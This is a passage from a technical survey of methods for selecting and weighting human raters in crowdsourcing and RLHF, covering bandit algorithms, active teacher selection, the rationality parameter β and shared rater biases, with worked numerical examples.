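*An Online Learning Approach to Improve the Quality of Crowdsourcing* (Liu and Liu, 2015) shows that the group with the most accurate majority always consists of the top few raters. An algorithm can therefore test the best rater, the best two and so on, instead of every combination. Liu and Liu also weight each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's estimated accuracy, which gives accurate raters more say, as the Dawid–Skene model does.

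### Three kinds of reward

An ordinary bandit algorithm observes a reward after each choice, but a rater's answer does not reveal whether it is correct. *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) treats this setting as a separate problem because the algorithm collects opinions without observing their value. To use an ordinary bandit, a developer has to construct a reward, and there are three main options.

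A rater's agreement with an expert is the most direct measure of accuracy, but if an expert labels every comparison, the developer hardly needs the raters. Measuring agreement with the majority requires no expert, but the algorithm then learns which raters agree with the group, and its regret measures lost agreement rather than lost accuracy. If the majority is systematically wrong, more rounds increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong raters.

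The mixed reward relies on the majority when raters agree strongly and on an expert when they don't. Suppose five independent raters, each 80% accurate, judge every comparison. They split three to two on about 26% of comparisons, and the majority is right on only 80% of those. Calling an expert for these close votes would correct about 88% of wrong majorities. But if raters share errors, they can be unanimously wrong, and the developer wouldn't call an expert for those comparisons.

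### A test of the mixed reward

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-efficient Crowdsourcing for Span-based Sequence Labeling*, compared all three rewards and suggested their method for RLHF. The conference version appeared in 2024. Their raters did not compare AI outputs. They marked stretches of text, called spans, in two datasets:

- 4,580 sentences of English news, in which 47 people marked the names of people, places, organisations and other entities;
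- 8,047 sentences about COVID-19 from the Chinese social network Weibo, in which 70 people marked positive and negative opinions.

To get a starting score, each rater first annotated one sentence that an expert also annotated. In every later round, the algorithm chose 20 raters, divided them into small groups, and gave each group one sentence. It then calculated each group's Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. If kappa was above a threshold, the algorithm treated the majority annotation as correct. Otherwise, an expert annotated the sentence. The algorithm then scored each rater against the majority or expert annotation and updated that rater's average.

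The score was F1, which combines the share of a rater's marked text that was correct with the share of the correct text that the rater found. It runs from 0 to 100. Spans that partly overlap the correct ones get partial credit. The table gives the average F1 of all the annotations collected, always measured against the experts. The middle three rows use the confidence-bound rule.

| How the algorithm chose raters | English names | Chinese opinions |
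|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.54 | 59.55 |
| Majority reward | 81.12 | 63.68 |
| Mixed reward | 81.48 | 65.25 |
| Expert reward | 81.45 | 65.60 |
| Best raters known in advance | 83.82 | 68.15 |

For English names, the majority reward achieved 97% of the expert reward's improvement, because the people who agreed with their group were nearly always the ones who agreed with the experts. For Chinese opinions, where people disagree more about what to mark, the majority reward achieved only 68% and the mixed reward 94%.

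The choice of reward mattered more for some selection rules than for others. On the Chinese data, switching from the expert reward to the majority reward lowered Thompson sampling's score from 65.63 to 61.34 and ε-greedy's from 65.72 to 64.05. The confidence-bound rule did best overall. Wang and colleagues' selection method also improved three language models trained on the Chinese annotations by 1.6 to 2.4 points.

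The savings in expert work depended on the kappa threshold and how many people annotated each sentence. The last column compares F1 under the mixed reward with F1 under the expert reward, where the paper gives that comparison.

| Data | Kappa threshold | Annotations per sentence | Expert cost saved | F1 relative to expert reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.45 | 4 | 88.57% | 99.86% |
| English | 0.65 | 4 | 65.97% | 100.04% |
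| English | 0.65 | 10 | 43.83% | Not stated |
| Chinese | 0.40 | 4 | 47.19% | 99.47% |
| Chinese | 0.80 | 4 | 6.6% | 100% |
| Chinese | 0.40 | 10 | 57.02% | Not stated |

These savings are relative to having an expert annotate every sentence, which few developers would do just to score raters. A more useful baseline is the majority reward, which needs an expert only for the starting scores. With four annotations per sentence, calling an expert for about 34% of the English sentences raised F1 by 0.36 points, and calling one for about 53% of the Chinese sentences raised it by 1.57 points. Whether this is worth the money depends on the expert's price, and for the English data it probably isn't.

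The threshold is also hard for a developer to choose without expert annotations. Wang and colleagues had them for all the sentences, so they could try values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and measure F1 against the experts' answers. The best value differed between the two datasets, and moving from four annotations to ten reduced the savings in English but increased them in Chinese, so a threshold from one project may not suit another.

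Kappa is also harder to use with preference comparisons, because each contains only one choice, whereas a sentence contains many words on which raters can agree or disagree. With four raters, Fleiss' kappa for a single comparison is −1/3 whether they split three to one or two to two, and it is undefined if they all agree. A developer would have to use the vote margin instead, or calculate kappa over a batch of similar comparisons.

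### How far the test could include shared errors

Most of the annotations in this experiment were artificial. Each Chinese rater had annotated an average of 368 of the 8,047 sentences, and each English rater an average of 350 of 4,580. The algorithm needed to be able to send any sentence to any rater, so Wang and colleagues generated the missing annotations, about 95% of the Chinese total and 92% of the English.

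A program generated each rater's annotations by altering the expert's. It shifted each span left or right, lengthened it or shortened it, and listed the possible results with their F1 scores. For each rater, it then picked a version that kept the rater's average F1 close to the real one. In the paper's example, a rater called Sam has a real average of 0.57. The two nearest candidates score 0.58 and 0.52, and the program picks the first because Sam's average so far is slightly too low.

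This procedure excludes several mistakes that real people share. The program never labels a person's name as a place, since it changes only the position and length of a span. It never marks an opinion in a sentence where the expert found none. It is also set to produce roughly the same score on every sentence, so the artificial data contains few sentences that nearly everyone would label wrongly. On such sentences, a confident majority would be wrong and the mixed reward would fail to trigger a call to an expert.

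Some shared errors could still appear by accident. A second rater with a real average of 0.56 could also get the candidate that scores 0.58, and make the same mistake as Sam. This is more likely for the English names, which average only 1.5 words, so there are few ways to get them partly wrong. A group could then agree on the same wrong boundary. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, and the cause would be similar average scores rather than a misleading sentence. The small share of real annotations may contain genuine shared errors, but too few to show how the method would perform on, say, a fluent answer that contains a false claim.

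Wang and colleagues also tested the method without any text. They drew each rater's score at random, using the rater's real average, and drew kappa at random between 0 and 1. The mixed reward scored 68.29, compared with 69.78 for the expert reward, 66.80 for the majority reward and 65.12 for random choice. The 59.88% reduction in expert use follows from the set-up, because kappa drawn this way exceeds the threshold of 0.4 about 60% of the time. The random kappa also meant that the simulation could not test the assumption that most needs testing, which is that kappa carries information about whether the majority is right.

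### Separate scores for each type of task

If each rater has a single score, medical questions can go to someone who earned that score on computer code. Liu, Shi and Sun note that many methods for choosing raters assume that a rater's expertise is the same in every context. *Bandit-Based Task Assignment for Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (Zhang, Ma and Sugiyama, 2015) instead gives each rater a separate weight for each type of task. This is a contextual bandit, in which the best choice depends on the situation. The developer has to sort the tasks into types beforehand.

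Their method, BBTA, starts by having every rater judge a few tasks of each type, with the majority vote as the answer. It then repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. Pick the task with the least certain weighted vote.
2. Calculate each rater's weight for that type of task as e^(−ηL), where L is the rater's accumulated penalty for disagreeing with the vote on that type.
3. Choose a rater at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
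4. If the answer differs from the weighted vote, add 1/p to the rater's penalty, where p was the chance of choosing that rater.

The number η controls how quickly the method favours raters with low penalties, and equals √(ln K / (tK)) for K raters and t tasks of that type so far. Suppose three raters have penalties of 2, 5 and 10 on coding questions when t = 25. Then η is 0.12, and their chances of getting the next coding question are 48%, 34% and 18%. If the third rater gets the question and gives an answer that differs from the vote, that rater's penalty rises by about 5.5, to 15.5. The large increase makes up for the mistakes that go unobserved when the method chooses other raters. The same rater may have a low penalty on history questions and receive many of those.

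The researchers compared BBTA with three other adaptive methods. They first simulated 30 to 50 raters on three datasets, dividing the tasks into three to five types. In six of nine cases, some raters guessed at random or were usually wrong on certain types of task, and BBTA was the most accurate in all six. In the other three, raters were at least 60% accurate on every type, and almost all the methods did well.

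Two tests used people's answers. On 800 questions about whether one sentence followed from another, many of the 164 raters were reliable and all the methods worked well. On 204 questions about sports, make-up and cooking, the 42 raters were less reliable and BBTA did best. Both tests were partly simulated, because not everyone had answered every question and the researchers filled the gaps with a statistical method that predicts missing answers from patterns in the rest.

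Zhang, Ma and Sugiyama also prove an upper limit on BBTA's regret, which grows with the square root of the budget. In the long run, the method therefore does almost as well as always using the best rater for each type. But the limit is too loose to be much use for a small project. For 42 raters and two types of task, it allows a regret of about 1,940 over 3,000 judgments, and even choosing raters at random might produce less. The limit falls to a tenth of a disagreement per judgment only after about 126,000 judgments. It covers the worst case, and the method may do much better in practice.

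*Task Selection for Bandit-Based Task Assignment in Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2015) found that BBTA's rule for picking tasks often did worse than picking them at random. One likely reason is that the rule considers only the margin between the two answers. If five of 30 equally weighted raters choose one answer and five choose the other, the margin is zero, so BBTA keeps requesting votes on that task instead of on one with a single vote. A rule that picks the task whose leading answer has the least total weight behind it would choose the task with one vote, and this rule was one of the best in the tests.

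### When a rater's score depends on the other raters

Ordinary bandit theory assumes that an option's reward doesn't depend on the algorithm's earlier choices. A reward for matching the majority breaks this assumption, because the algorithm also chose the raters who formed the majority.

Like average kappa, this reward can rank a rater with accurate colleagues above a better rater with inaccurate ones. As a bandit sends more work to the top-scoring raters, each rater's colleagues change, so scores from different weeks aren't strictly comparable.

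In BBTA, the order of the answers matters too. The weighted vote includes the answer being scored, so the first rater to judge a task always matches the vote. If a second rater disagrees, the vote goes to whichever rater has the higher weight. BBTA prioritizes tasks without votes, so for roughly the first pass through the tasks, its scores don't help distinguish better raters from worse ones. This may help explain why BBTA did worst when the researchers skipped the opening phase in which everyone judged the same tasks. They acknowledge that losses could depend on earlier choices and leave the problem for future work.

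Liu and Liu make scores comparable by sending certain test tasks to every rater. The algorithm treats the majority answer of the whole pool as correct and keeps adding tests as work continues. They assume that average accuracy is above one half and that the pool is large enough for its majority to be right more often than not. A pool of 4 raters is large enough if average accuracy is 80%, 35 if it is 60% and 139 if it is 55%. Under these assumptions, regret grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of tasks, much more slowly than BBTA's limit. Regret is larger when the majority's accuracy is closer to chance.

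They also send the same test to raters several times and combine the answers, which helps only if raters judge it afresh each time. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (Heinecke and Reyzin, 2019) assumes instead that a rater who sees an example again gives the same answer. This seems more realistic for preference comparisons that people remember. If so, new test comparisons are more useful than repeats.

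### Paying for overlap

A majority reward needs several people to judge the same comparison. Collecting five judgments on each of 10,000 comparisons would raise the cost in the earlier example from $30,000 to $150,000.

Heinecke and Reyzin have raters judge the same comparisons only at the start. Many raters judge a small set, the majority answers become the key, and a bandit uses the key to find the best raters. Those raters then judge the remaining comparisons, with one rater per comparison. If 40 raters judge 50 shared comparisons and the chosen ones judge the remaining 9,950, the total is $35,850. The plan depends on raters making errors independently, and after the first stage the developer has no overlapping judgments to check for a change in quality. Giving 500 of the later comparisons to three raters instead of one would add $3,000.

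Another approach is to decide, as votes come in, whether to ask more raters. Abraham and colleagues suggest stopping when the lead of the most popular answer exceeds C√N, where N is the number of votes and C sets the level of caution. With C = 1.5, a vote of three to nothing is enough. With one dissenting vote, it takes five to one, and with two, seven to two. The rule therefore collects few votes on comparisons where raters agree, even if they agree on the wrong answer. *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (2024) applies the same idea to more complicated annotations and leaves the stopping threshold to the developer, since it depends on the cost of labels and the acceptable error.

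*Learning to Predict the Wisdom of Crowds* (Ertekin, Hirsh and Rudin, 2012) introduced CrowdSense, which decides both which raters to ask and when to stop. For each item, it asks the two raters with the best records and one other chosen at random. It adds the next-best rater only if that person's vote could reverse the result or bring it close to a tie. Suppose the first three raters have quality scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the next-best has 0.7. If all three agree, their combined lead is 2.3, and one more vote can't change much. If the third disagrees, the lead is 1.1, and the fourth rater could cut it to 0.4, so CrowdSense would ask for another vote if it were set cautiously.

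On four datasets, CrowdSense matched the full crowd's majority more often than a rival method did with the same number of votes. But the raters in two of the datasets were mostly machine-learning programs, and in the other two the researchers had added random errors to some raters' votes. More importantly, CrowdSense is designed to predict the whole crowd's answer. This suits a developer who wants to know popular taste, but on a question of fact it would reproduce the crowd's mistakes with fewer votes.

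A developer can save more by keeping the best raters for difficult comparisons. In *How Many Workers to Ask?*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014) analysed 250,000 answers from about 3,000 people on Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform. Good and poor raters did almost equally well on easy items but differed greatly on hard ones. They therefore treat each item as easy at first and give more weight to good raters as the item takes more votes to settle. They counted the majority vote of at least 50 people per item as the correct answer, so a "good" rater here is one who tended to agree with the majority.

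### Changing raters and late scores

Raters get more accurate with practice and less accurate when they are tired. *Online Decision Making in Crowdsourcing Markets* (Slivkins and Vaughan, 2013) lists such changes among the reasons why standard bandit models fit crowdsourcing poorly. Suppose Ana gets 90% of her first 500 comparisons right, then becomes bored and gets 60% of the next 100 right. Her overall average is still 85%, so the algorithm keeps sending her work. An average of only her last 100 answers would show the drop, but it has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the algorithm has to keep testing people whose old scores no longer count.

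If a new rater starts poorly because they misread the instructions, ε-greedy may send them almost no further comparisons, so the developer never sees them improve. Giving every rater a minimum number of comparisons, or a second trial after training, would help.

Scores can also arrive late. A majority reward can't be computed until enough people have answered, and vendors often deliver judgments in weekly batches. With the records from just before round 8 of the worked example, the confidence-bound rule would send a whole batch of 100 comparisons to Ana, whose only answer so far was wrong. Thompson sampling would draw again for each comparison and send about 64 to Ben, 25 to Carla and 10 to Ana. Thompson sampling is therefore safer for batches, unless the developer limits each rater's share.

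Slivkins and Vaughan also ask how easily workers can abandon one identity and create another. Confidence-bound rules are vulnerable to this because they give the largest bonus to accounts with no history. If opening an account is easy, a careless rater can escape a bad record and immediately receive more work. The developer or vendor needs to check identities before an algorithm can learn much about individual raters.

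## Choosing the rater whose answer will teach the reward model most

Bandit algorithms favour raters who give correct answers, or at least the majority's answers. Another group of methods, developed largely at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, picks the rater whose next answer will probably improve the reward model most. This is often, but not always, the most accurate rater. If the reward model already predicts which output is better but not by how much, a near-perfect rater's answer adds nothing, whereas a less reliable rater's mistakes show how close the two outputs are.

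### What a rater's mistakes reveal

*Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that recommends AI conferences. A conference's value depends on how relevant its papers are. The system can't observe this and can only query professors about which of two types of paper is more relevant. Suppose benchmark papers are known to be worth 5 points and theory papers 1, but application papers could be worth either 6 or 8. The table shows the average value of a paper from each of two conferences.

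| Value of application papers | ICLR (80% application, 20% theory) | ICML (20% application, 80% benchmark) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

Which conference is better therefore depends on whether application papers beat benchmark papers by 3 points or by 1. In each case, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance that a professor prefers the application paper.

| Professor's β | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
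|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 50.75% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% |

The professor with β = 50 gives the same answer whether the gap is 1 or 3. Over 20 answers, the professor with β = 1 would make about five mistakes if the gap is 1 and about one if it is 3, so the number of mistakes is good evidence of the gap's size. The professor with β = 0.01 also makes mistakes at a slightly lower rate when the gap is 3, but it would take about 40,000 answers for the difference between the two error rates to reach twice its standard error.

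The information in a rater's answer can be measured in bits. An answer carries 1 bit if it settles a question with two equally likely outcomes, and 0 bits if it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

| What the system doesn't know | β = 0.01 | β = 1 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which type is better (gap of +2 or −2) | Under 0.001 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| By how much (gap of 1 or 3) | Under 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

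The most reliable professor is the best choice for the question in the top row but useless for the one below it. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports a similar effect in simulations where a robot infers people's goals from their actions. The robot learned more from some kinds of irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour, provided it had a correct model of the irrationality.

The advantage of noisy raters depends on which questions the system can ask. If it could ask the professor with β = 50 to choose between the two conferences directly, one answer would be enough. Even if they make no mistakes, reliable raters who compare many varied outputs can also reveal tradeoffs, such as how much accuracy people would give up for brevity. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls relying on noise with the exact shape the formula assumes "an undesirable crutch"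 for an algorithm.

### From the most reliable rater to the most informative answer

Daniels-Koch and Freedman used the simplest rule, sending each comparison to the rater with the highest β for it. No rater was reliable on comparisons between movements from two raters' specialities, so the researchers also tried pairing similar movements. The average reward rose from 890 to 950 on walking but fell from 756 to 580 on pole-balancing, possibly because comparing near-identical movements teaches the reward model little. A hybrid rule, which also favoured pairs on which several reward models disagreed, scored 939 on walking and 794 on pole-balancing. These results are rough because each method had only five runs.

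Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, replaced the highest-β rule with a calculation of what each answer would be worth. Their system represents the reward as a weighted sum of an item's features and keeps a probability for every possible set of weights. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw two items at random.
2. For each rater, work out how the probabilities would change after each possible answer.
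3. Calculate how far the updated beliefs would be from the truth, averaged over both answers and all the weights that the system considers possible.
4. Ask the rater with the lowest expected error, and update the probabilities.

They tested this on simulated restaurant recommendations, where the features were cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant was vegan-friendly. The 21 raters had β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, repeated with 100 different sets of true weights, the rule gave more accurate estimates of the weights than always asking the rater with the highest β, always asking one with β = 1, or choosing at random. It selected high-β raters first, whose answers quickly showed which restaurants were better, and moved to lower-β raters once the main uncertainty was how much better those restaurants were.

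The "noisy" raters in this experiment were often very accurate. Weights ran from −10 to 10 and cleanliness from 1 to 10, so two restaurants could easily be 15 points apart. Even a rater with β = 0.2 picks the better of two such restaurants 95% of the time. The result therefore supports using raters who sometimes make mistakes on close calls, but not hiring careless raters.

### Deciding whether to ask at all

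Barnett and colleagues' rule looks only one answer ahead, treats every rater as equally expensive, and never has to stop asking questions and do something useful. Freedman and colleagues add these considerations in the version of Active Teacher Selection published in May 2026. They call the problem a hidden utility bandit. It has four main parts:

- items, such as types of paper, each with a value that the system can't observe;
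- options, such as conferences, each of which produces items in unknown proportions;
- raters, each with a known β and a price, who all share the same values;
- a discount factor, which makes early rewards count for more than later ones.

At each step, the system either chooses a conference or pays a rater to compare two randomly chosen types of paper. When it chooses a conference, it sees which type of paper comes out and earns the paper's value, but doesn't see that value. When it pays a rater, it earns nothing that turn. Unlike in an ordinary bandit, choosing an option reveals only what each conference publishes, so the system has to learn the papers' values from raters.

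Asking a rater can lose more points than the answer gains. In the earlier example, suppose the system considers 6 and 8 equally likely values for application papers. ICLR is then worth 5.8 points a day on average and ICML 5.4, so if the system didn't ask, it would choose ICLR. If it knew the true value, it would average 5.9. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Freedman and colleagues use, the whole future is worth about 100 days, so perfect knowledge would add about 10 points in total. Each question uses up a day on which a recommendation would have earned 5.8 points. One question would be worthwhile if the answer settled the matter, but two would not, and the system would have to ask the professor with β = 1 many more than two. The best decision is to recommend ICLR and accept the risk that ICML is better.

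To make such decisions, Active Teacher Selection treats the bandit as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for planning when some facts are hidden. Here the hidden facts are the value of each type of paper and the mix of types at each conference, neither of which changes. The system assigns a probability to each possible combination of these facts and updates the probabilities whenever it sees a paper or gets an answer.

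An exact plan would have to cover every sequence of future actions and answers, which is usually impossible to compute. Freedman and colleagues use an approximate solver called POMCPOW. It samples possible versions of the hidden facts, simulates what would follow from each available action, and builds a tree of the results. At the ends of the branches, it estimates the remaining reward by assuming the system will keep choosing the conference that looks best at that point. The system takes the action with the highest estimated total reward, observes the result and plans again. The choice approaches the best possible one as the number of simulations grows, but Freedman and colleagues have no guarantee for a limited number.

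### Conferences and vaccines

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on 20 versions of the conference problem, running each version 25 times for 1,000 steps. The three professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. They charged nothing, so the only downside of asking a question was the lost turn. The main baselines imitated the usual RLHF schedule. They mixed random recommendations with questions for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimated the value of each type of paper once, and then always recommended the conference that looked best.

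Active Teacher Selection earned the most discounted reward and estimated the papers' values most accurately. The baselines with 100 and 200 steps of exploration found the best conference about as often but lost more recommendations while exploring. When the researchers charged for answers, Active Teacher Selection asked fewer questions as prices rose, took longer to find the best conference, and earned slightly less.

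The baselines were at a serious disadvantage because they based their estimates on the professor with β = 0.01, who is nearly guessing. If this professor preferred application papers in 20 of 33 comparisons, which could easily happen by chance, the baselines' formula would put the gap at 43 points when the true gap might be 3. Part of Active Teacher Selection's lead may therefore come from access to a better professor.

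Freedman and colleagues also tested a version that decided when to ask but was assigned a random professor each time. It chose all the conferences about equally often and usually failed to identify the best one. Choosing the professor made a large difference, but this doesn't show that noisy raters are useful. One professor answered at random and another almost at random, so about two thirds of the randomly assigned questions were wasted. The researchers don't report a version that always asked the professor with β = 50, which might have done just as well.

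Their other experiment was a simulated COVID-19 vaccine trial, in which medical tests took the place of raters. At each step, the system either chose an option for a patient (vaccine A, vaccine B or no vaccine) or ran a test. The tests were a symptom survey ($1.20), an antigen test ($42) and a laboratory PCR test ($62), and the researchers converted these prices to small deductions from the reward. The reward was 8 points for a patient without symptoms, 3 for one with a cough and 0.5 for one with a fever. On average, vaccine A earned 7.5 points, vaccine B 5.75 and no vaccine 5.0.

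A baseline that chose among these three options at random and never ran a test earned about 6.1 points a step, slightly more than Active Teacher Selection. A developer who compared the two methods by reward alone would therefore choose the baseline, even though only Active Teacher Selection learned that vaccine A was best. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the baseline earned more because it lost no reward to testing. The turns spent on tests probably mattered more than the fees, since the highest fee was 0.31 points and a turn was worth about 6. A system that knew vaccine A was best but spent a fifth of its turns on tests would earn no more than random choice.

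The simulated tests were probably also more reliable than real ones. With the β values the researchers used, the survey would correctly distinguish a patient without symptoms from one with a fever 94% of the time, and the other two tests would almost never be wrong.

### Choosing the comparison and the rater together

In the hidden utility bandit, the system chooses the rater but the comparison is random, so it may pay an expert to answer a question that doesn't matter. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the rater and the comparison together. Their method also lets each rater's β vary by subject.

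They assume that an output's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the aim is to estimate the weights. Each answer adds the following amount to a table called the information matrix:

β² × p(1 − p) × zzᵀ

Here p is the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first output, and z lists the differences between the two outputs' features. A high β increases the first factor but pushes p towards 0 or 1, which shrinks the second. D-optimal design means choosing the comparison and rater that maximize the determinant of the matrix. With a larger determinant, a smaller range of weights fits the data.

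Suppose outputs have two features, accuracy and brevity, and the system estimates that a unit of each is worth 1 point. It has 4 units of information about the weight on accuracy and 1 about the weight on brevity. The two don't overlap, so the determinant is 4 × 1 = 4. The system can ask about a pair that differs by one unit of either accuracy or brevity. The table shows the determinant after each choice.

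| Rater | Chance of picking the better output | Information added | Determinant after accuracy pair | Determinant after brevity pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, β = 5 | 99% | 0.17 | 4.17 | 4.66 |
| Ben, β = 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 4.42 | 5.68 |
| Carla, β = 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 4.06 | 4.24 |

The method would select Ben for the brevity pair, because the system's estimate for brevity is less certain and Ana's answer is too predictable. If the system instead estimated that a unit of brevity was worth 0.25 points, Ana would be right 78% of the time on the brevity pair, and asking her would raise the determinant to 21.3, compared with 7.8 for Ben.

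For a given gap, the formula implies that a rater's answer is most informative when β times the gap is about 2.4, which means the rater is right about 92% of the time. Close calls should therefore go to the most reliable raters, while less reliable raters can be more useful on easy pairs. This applies when the goal is to estimate the weights. A developer who only needs to know which of two outputs is better should ask the most accurate rater.

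Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method gives the smallest possible region of uncertainty for its model. In a simulation with 20 raters and 10,000 possible comparisons, they measured how far the estimated weights were from the true ones after 1,000 answers:

| What the method chose | Average error |
|---|---|
| Comparison and rater | 1.25 |
| Comparison only | 1.48 |
| Rater only | 2.16 |
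| Neither (both random) | 3.30 |

Choosing good comparisons helped more than choosing good raters, and doing both helped most.

The gains were smaller in a test on PRISM. The researchers divided its raters into 14 groups and its conversations into 22 topics, estimated a β for each combination, and allowed each method 5,000 comparisons. They used the resulting reward models to pick the best of two to four replies. When the methods selected comparisons in batches of 50, the replies picked by the dual method's reward model had an average human score of 69.7 out of 100, compared with 68.7 for random choice, 69.3 for choosing only raters, and 68.4 for choosing only comparisons. On separate benchmarks, the dual method identified the better reply 91% of the time on an easy set of general questions, compared with 79% for random choice. On six sets of programming tasks, it did so only 56% to 63% of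 the time.

PRISM is also an awkward test of rater selection because each conversation has only one rater, so the data can't show how someone from another group would have answered. The budget of 5,000 doesn't include the preference data needed to estimate β. The researchers fix the scale of β by setting it to 1 for every group on the first topic, which assumes all 14 groups are equally reliable on that topic.

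### If β is wrong

These methods use a rater's mistakes as evidence about the gap between outputs, so they require an accurate estimate of how often the rater normally makes mistakes. Suppose the system uses β = 1 for a professor whose true β is 1/3. If application papers are 3 points better than benchmark papers, the professor will prefer them 73% of the time. The system will then estimate the gap as 1 point and recommend ICML, when ICLR is better. More answers from the same professor will increase its confidence in the wrong estimate.

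*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β, the rationality level, can badly damage reward learning. Fitting β to people's answers helped, even when those people had systematic biases the model didn't represent. Developers can estimate β from raters' choices, but without an answer key those estimates rely on agreement and all its assumptions.

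Liu and colleagues' method performed stably when they tested it with β values that were too high by a random amount of up to 3. The true values ranged from 0 to 2. However, they describe using the wrong values only to select comparisons and raters. A wrong β does more harm when the system also uses it to interpret the answers, as in the example of the professor.

Even a well-estimated β is misleading if the rater's mistakes come from carelessness and don't depend on the gap. If someone clicks the wrong button on one comparison in five, a system that assumes β = 1 will estimate that every pair is about 1.4 points apart. High-β raters are safer when the developer doesn't know why people make mistakes, because the system then depends less on how it interprets errors.

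### If raters have different values

All the methods above assume that raters have the same preferences. Suppose half the raters think a brief reply is 2 points better than a detailed one, the other half think it is 2 points worse, and everyone has β = 1. Each reply wins half the comparisons, so the reward model learns that the two are equally good, although no rater thinks so.

Estimating a separate β for each rater can make the result worse. Once the system has learned to favor brevity, it assigns a β of about 0, the lowest value allowed, to a rater who consistently prefers detail. It then treats that rater's answers as noise and stops requesting them.

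*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) instead gives each rater a separate reward model. Each model is a weighted mix of a few shared scoring functions, so the system needs only a few comparisons to fit the weights for a new person. But a rater's choices depend only on the product of β, the rater's reliability, and the gap in reward between the two answers, so a reliable person with mild preferences looks the same as an unreliable person with strong ones. The developer also has to decide whose reward model to use. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey lists the average across raters, a model for each subgroup, a model for each person, and a compromise that works reasonably well for everyone. A rule for choosing informative raters can't settle this, because which raters are informative depends on which of these the developer wants to learn.

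### If the reward function is too large to search

Active Teacher Selection tracks every possible combination of hidden values. With three types of paper and ten possible values for each, there are 1,000 combinations, not counting the mix of papers at each conference. A reward model with 3,072 features, the number in Liu and colleagues' test, would have 10^3072 combinations. Freedman and colleagues suggest replacing the full list with approximations, such as several neural networks whose disagreement indicates uncertainty, but they haven't tested this.

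Liu and colleagues avoid the list by fixing the features in advance and learning only the weights. If the features leave out something people care about, such as whether a citation is real, collecting more comparisons can't correct the omission. The calculation is also slow. One simulated run with five features took about 1,000 seconds when the method chose one comparison at a time. Choosing 100 at a time reduced this to 18 seconds but raised the average error from 1.25 to 1.35.

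Choosing informative comparisons, at least, can work for large language models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used a reward model's uncertainty to decide which replies to compare, and matched or beat standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. The method for choosing comparisons in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) usually did at least as well as competing methods when a program supplied perfectly consistent answers. But when crowdworkers judged simulated movement, none of the methods that chose comparisons did better than picking them at random.

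## Errors that raters share, and raters who aim to agree

Without an answer key, bandits and active-learning methods both use agreement among raters to estimate who is reliable. Agreement is a poor measure of reliability if many raters make the same mistakes, or if raters know that agreeing earns them more work and change their answers to match.

### When the better rater agrees less

Suppose the longer of two answers is better on 70% of comparisons and worse on the other 30%. Three raters favour length, so they are right 90% of the time when the longer answer is better but only 20% when it is worse. A fourth rater reads carefully and is right 80% of the time on both kinds of comparison. Apart from the three raters' shared preference for length, all four make their mistakes independently.

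The length-favouring raters have an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and the careful rater has an accuracy of 0.80. Applying the agreement identity to each kind of comparison separately gives their agreement:

| Pair of raters | Longer answer is better | Longer answer is worse | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two length-favouring raters | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.778 |
| One length-favouring rater and the careful rater | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.614 |

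Each length-favouring rater therefore agrees with the other three raters 72% of the time on average, while the careful rater agrees with the other three only 61% of the time.

A bandit that rewards agreement eventually sends almost every comparison to the length-favouring raters. This loses an average of 0.11 correct labels per comparison, or 110 over 1,000 comparisons. The bandit's regret looks small if the developer measures it in agreement, but the bandit keeps losing correct labels for as long as it runs. The data may even seem to improve, because average agreement between raters rises from 70% to 78% once the careful rater stops getting work. Their average accuracy falls from 72% to 69%.

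The three-rater formula doesn't help, because it assumes conditional independence. It would estimate the length-favouring raters' accuracy at 87% and the careful rater's at 65%. The check with a fourth rater wouldn't detect the problem either, because the three length-favouring raters are interchangeable, which makes the products that the check compares exactly equal.

Length-favouring raters can have a higher average agreement than careful raters even when they are a minority. They agree with one another 78% of the time, whereas two careful raters would agree only 68% of the time, so 30 length-favouring raters in a pool of 100 would be enough. Scoring everyone against the majority vote of the whole pool would solve the problem here, because that majority would nearly always be right. It would stop working once more than half the pool favoured length.

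Agreement also ranks the original four raters the same way however often the longer answer is worse. If the longer answer is worse in fewer than one comparison in seven, the length-favouring raters really are more accurate. The developer can't tell whether the ranking is right without knowing how often the longer answer is worse, which agreement doesn't measure.

### Length, tone, order and fatigue

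Yang and colleagues came close to testing this situation when they reversed the length difference between legal documents. The better document was longer in 99.3% of the original pairs. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of the reversed pairs. They had chosen the better document in 70.3% of the original pairs, but chose it in only 43.7% of the reversed pairs, where the weaker document was longer.

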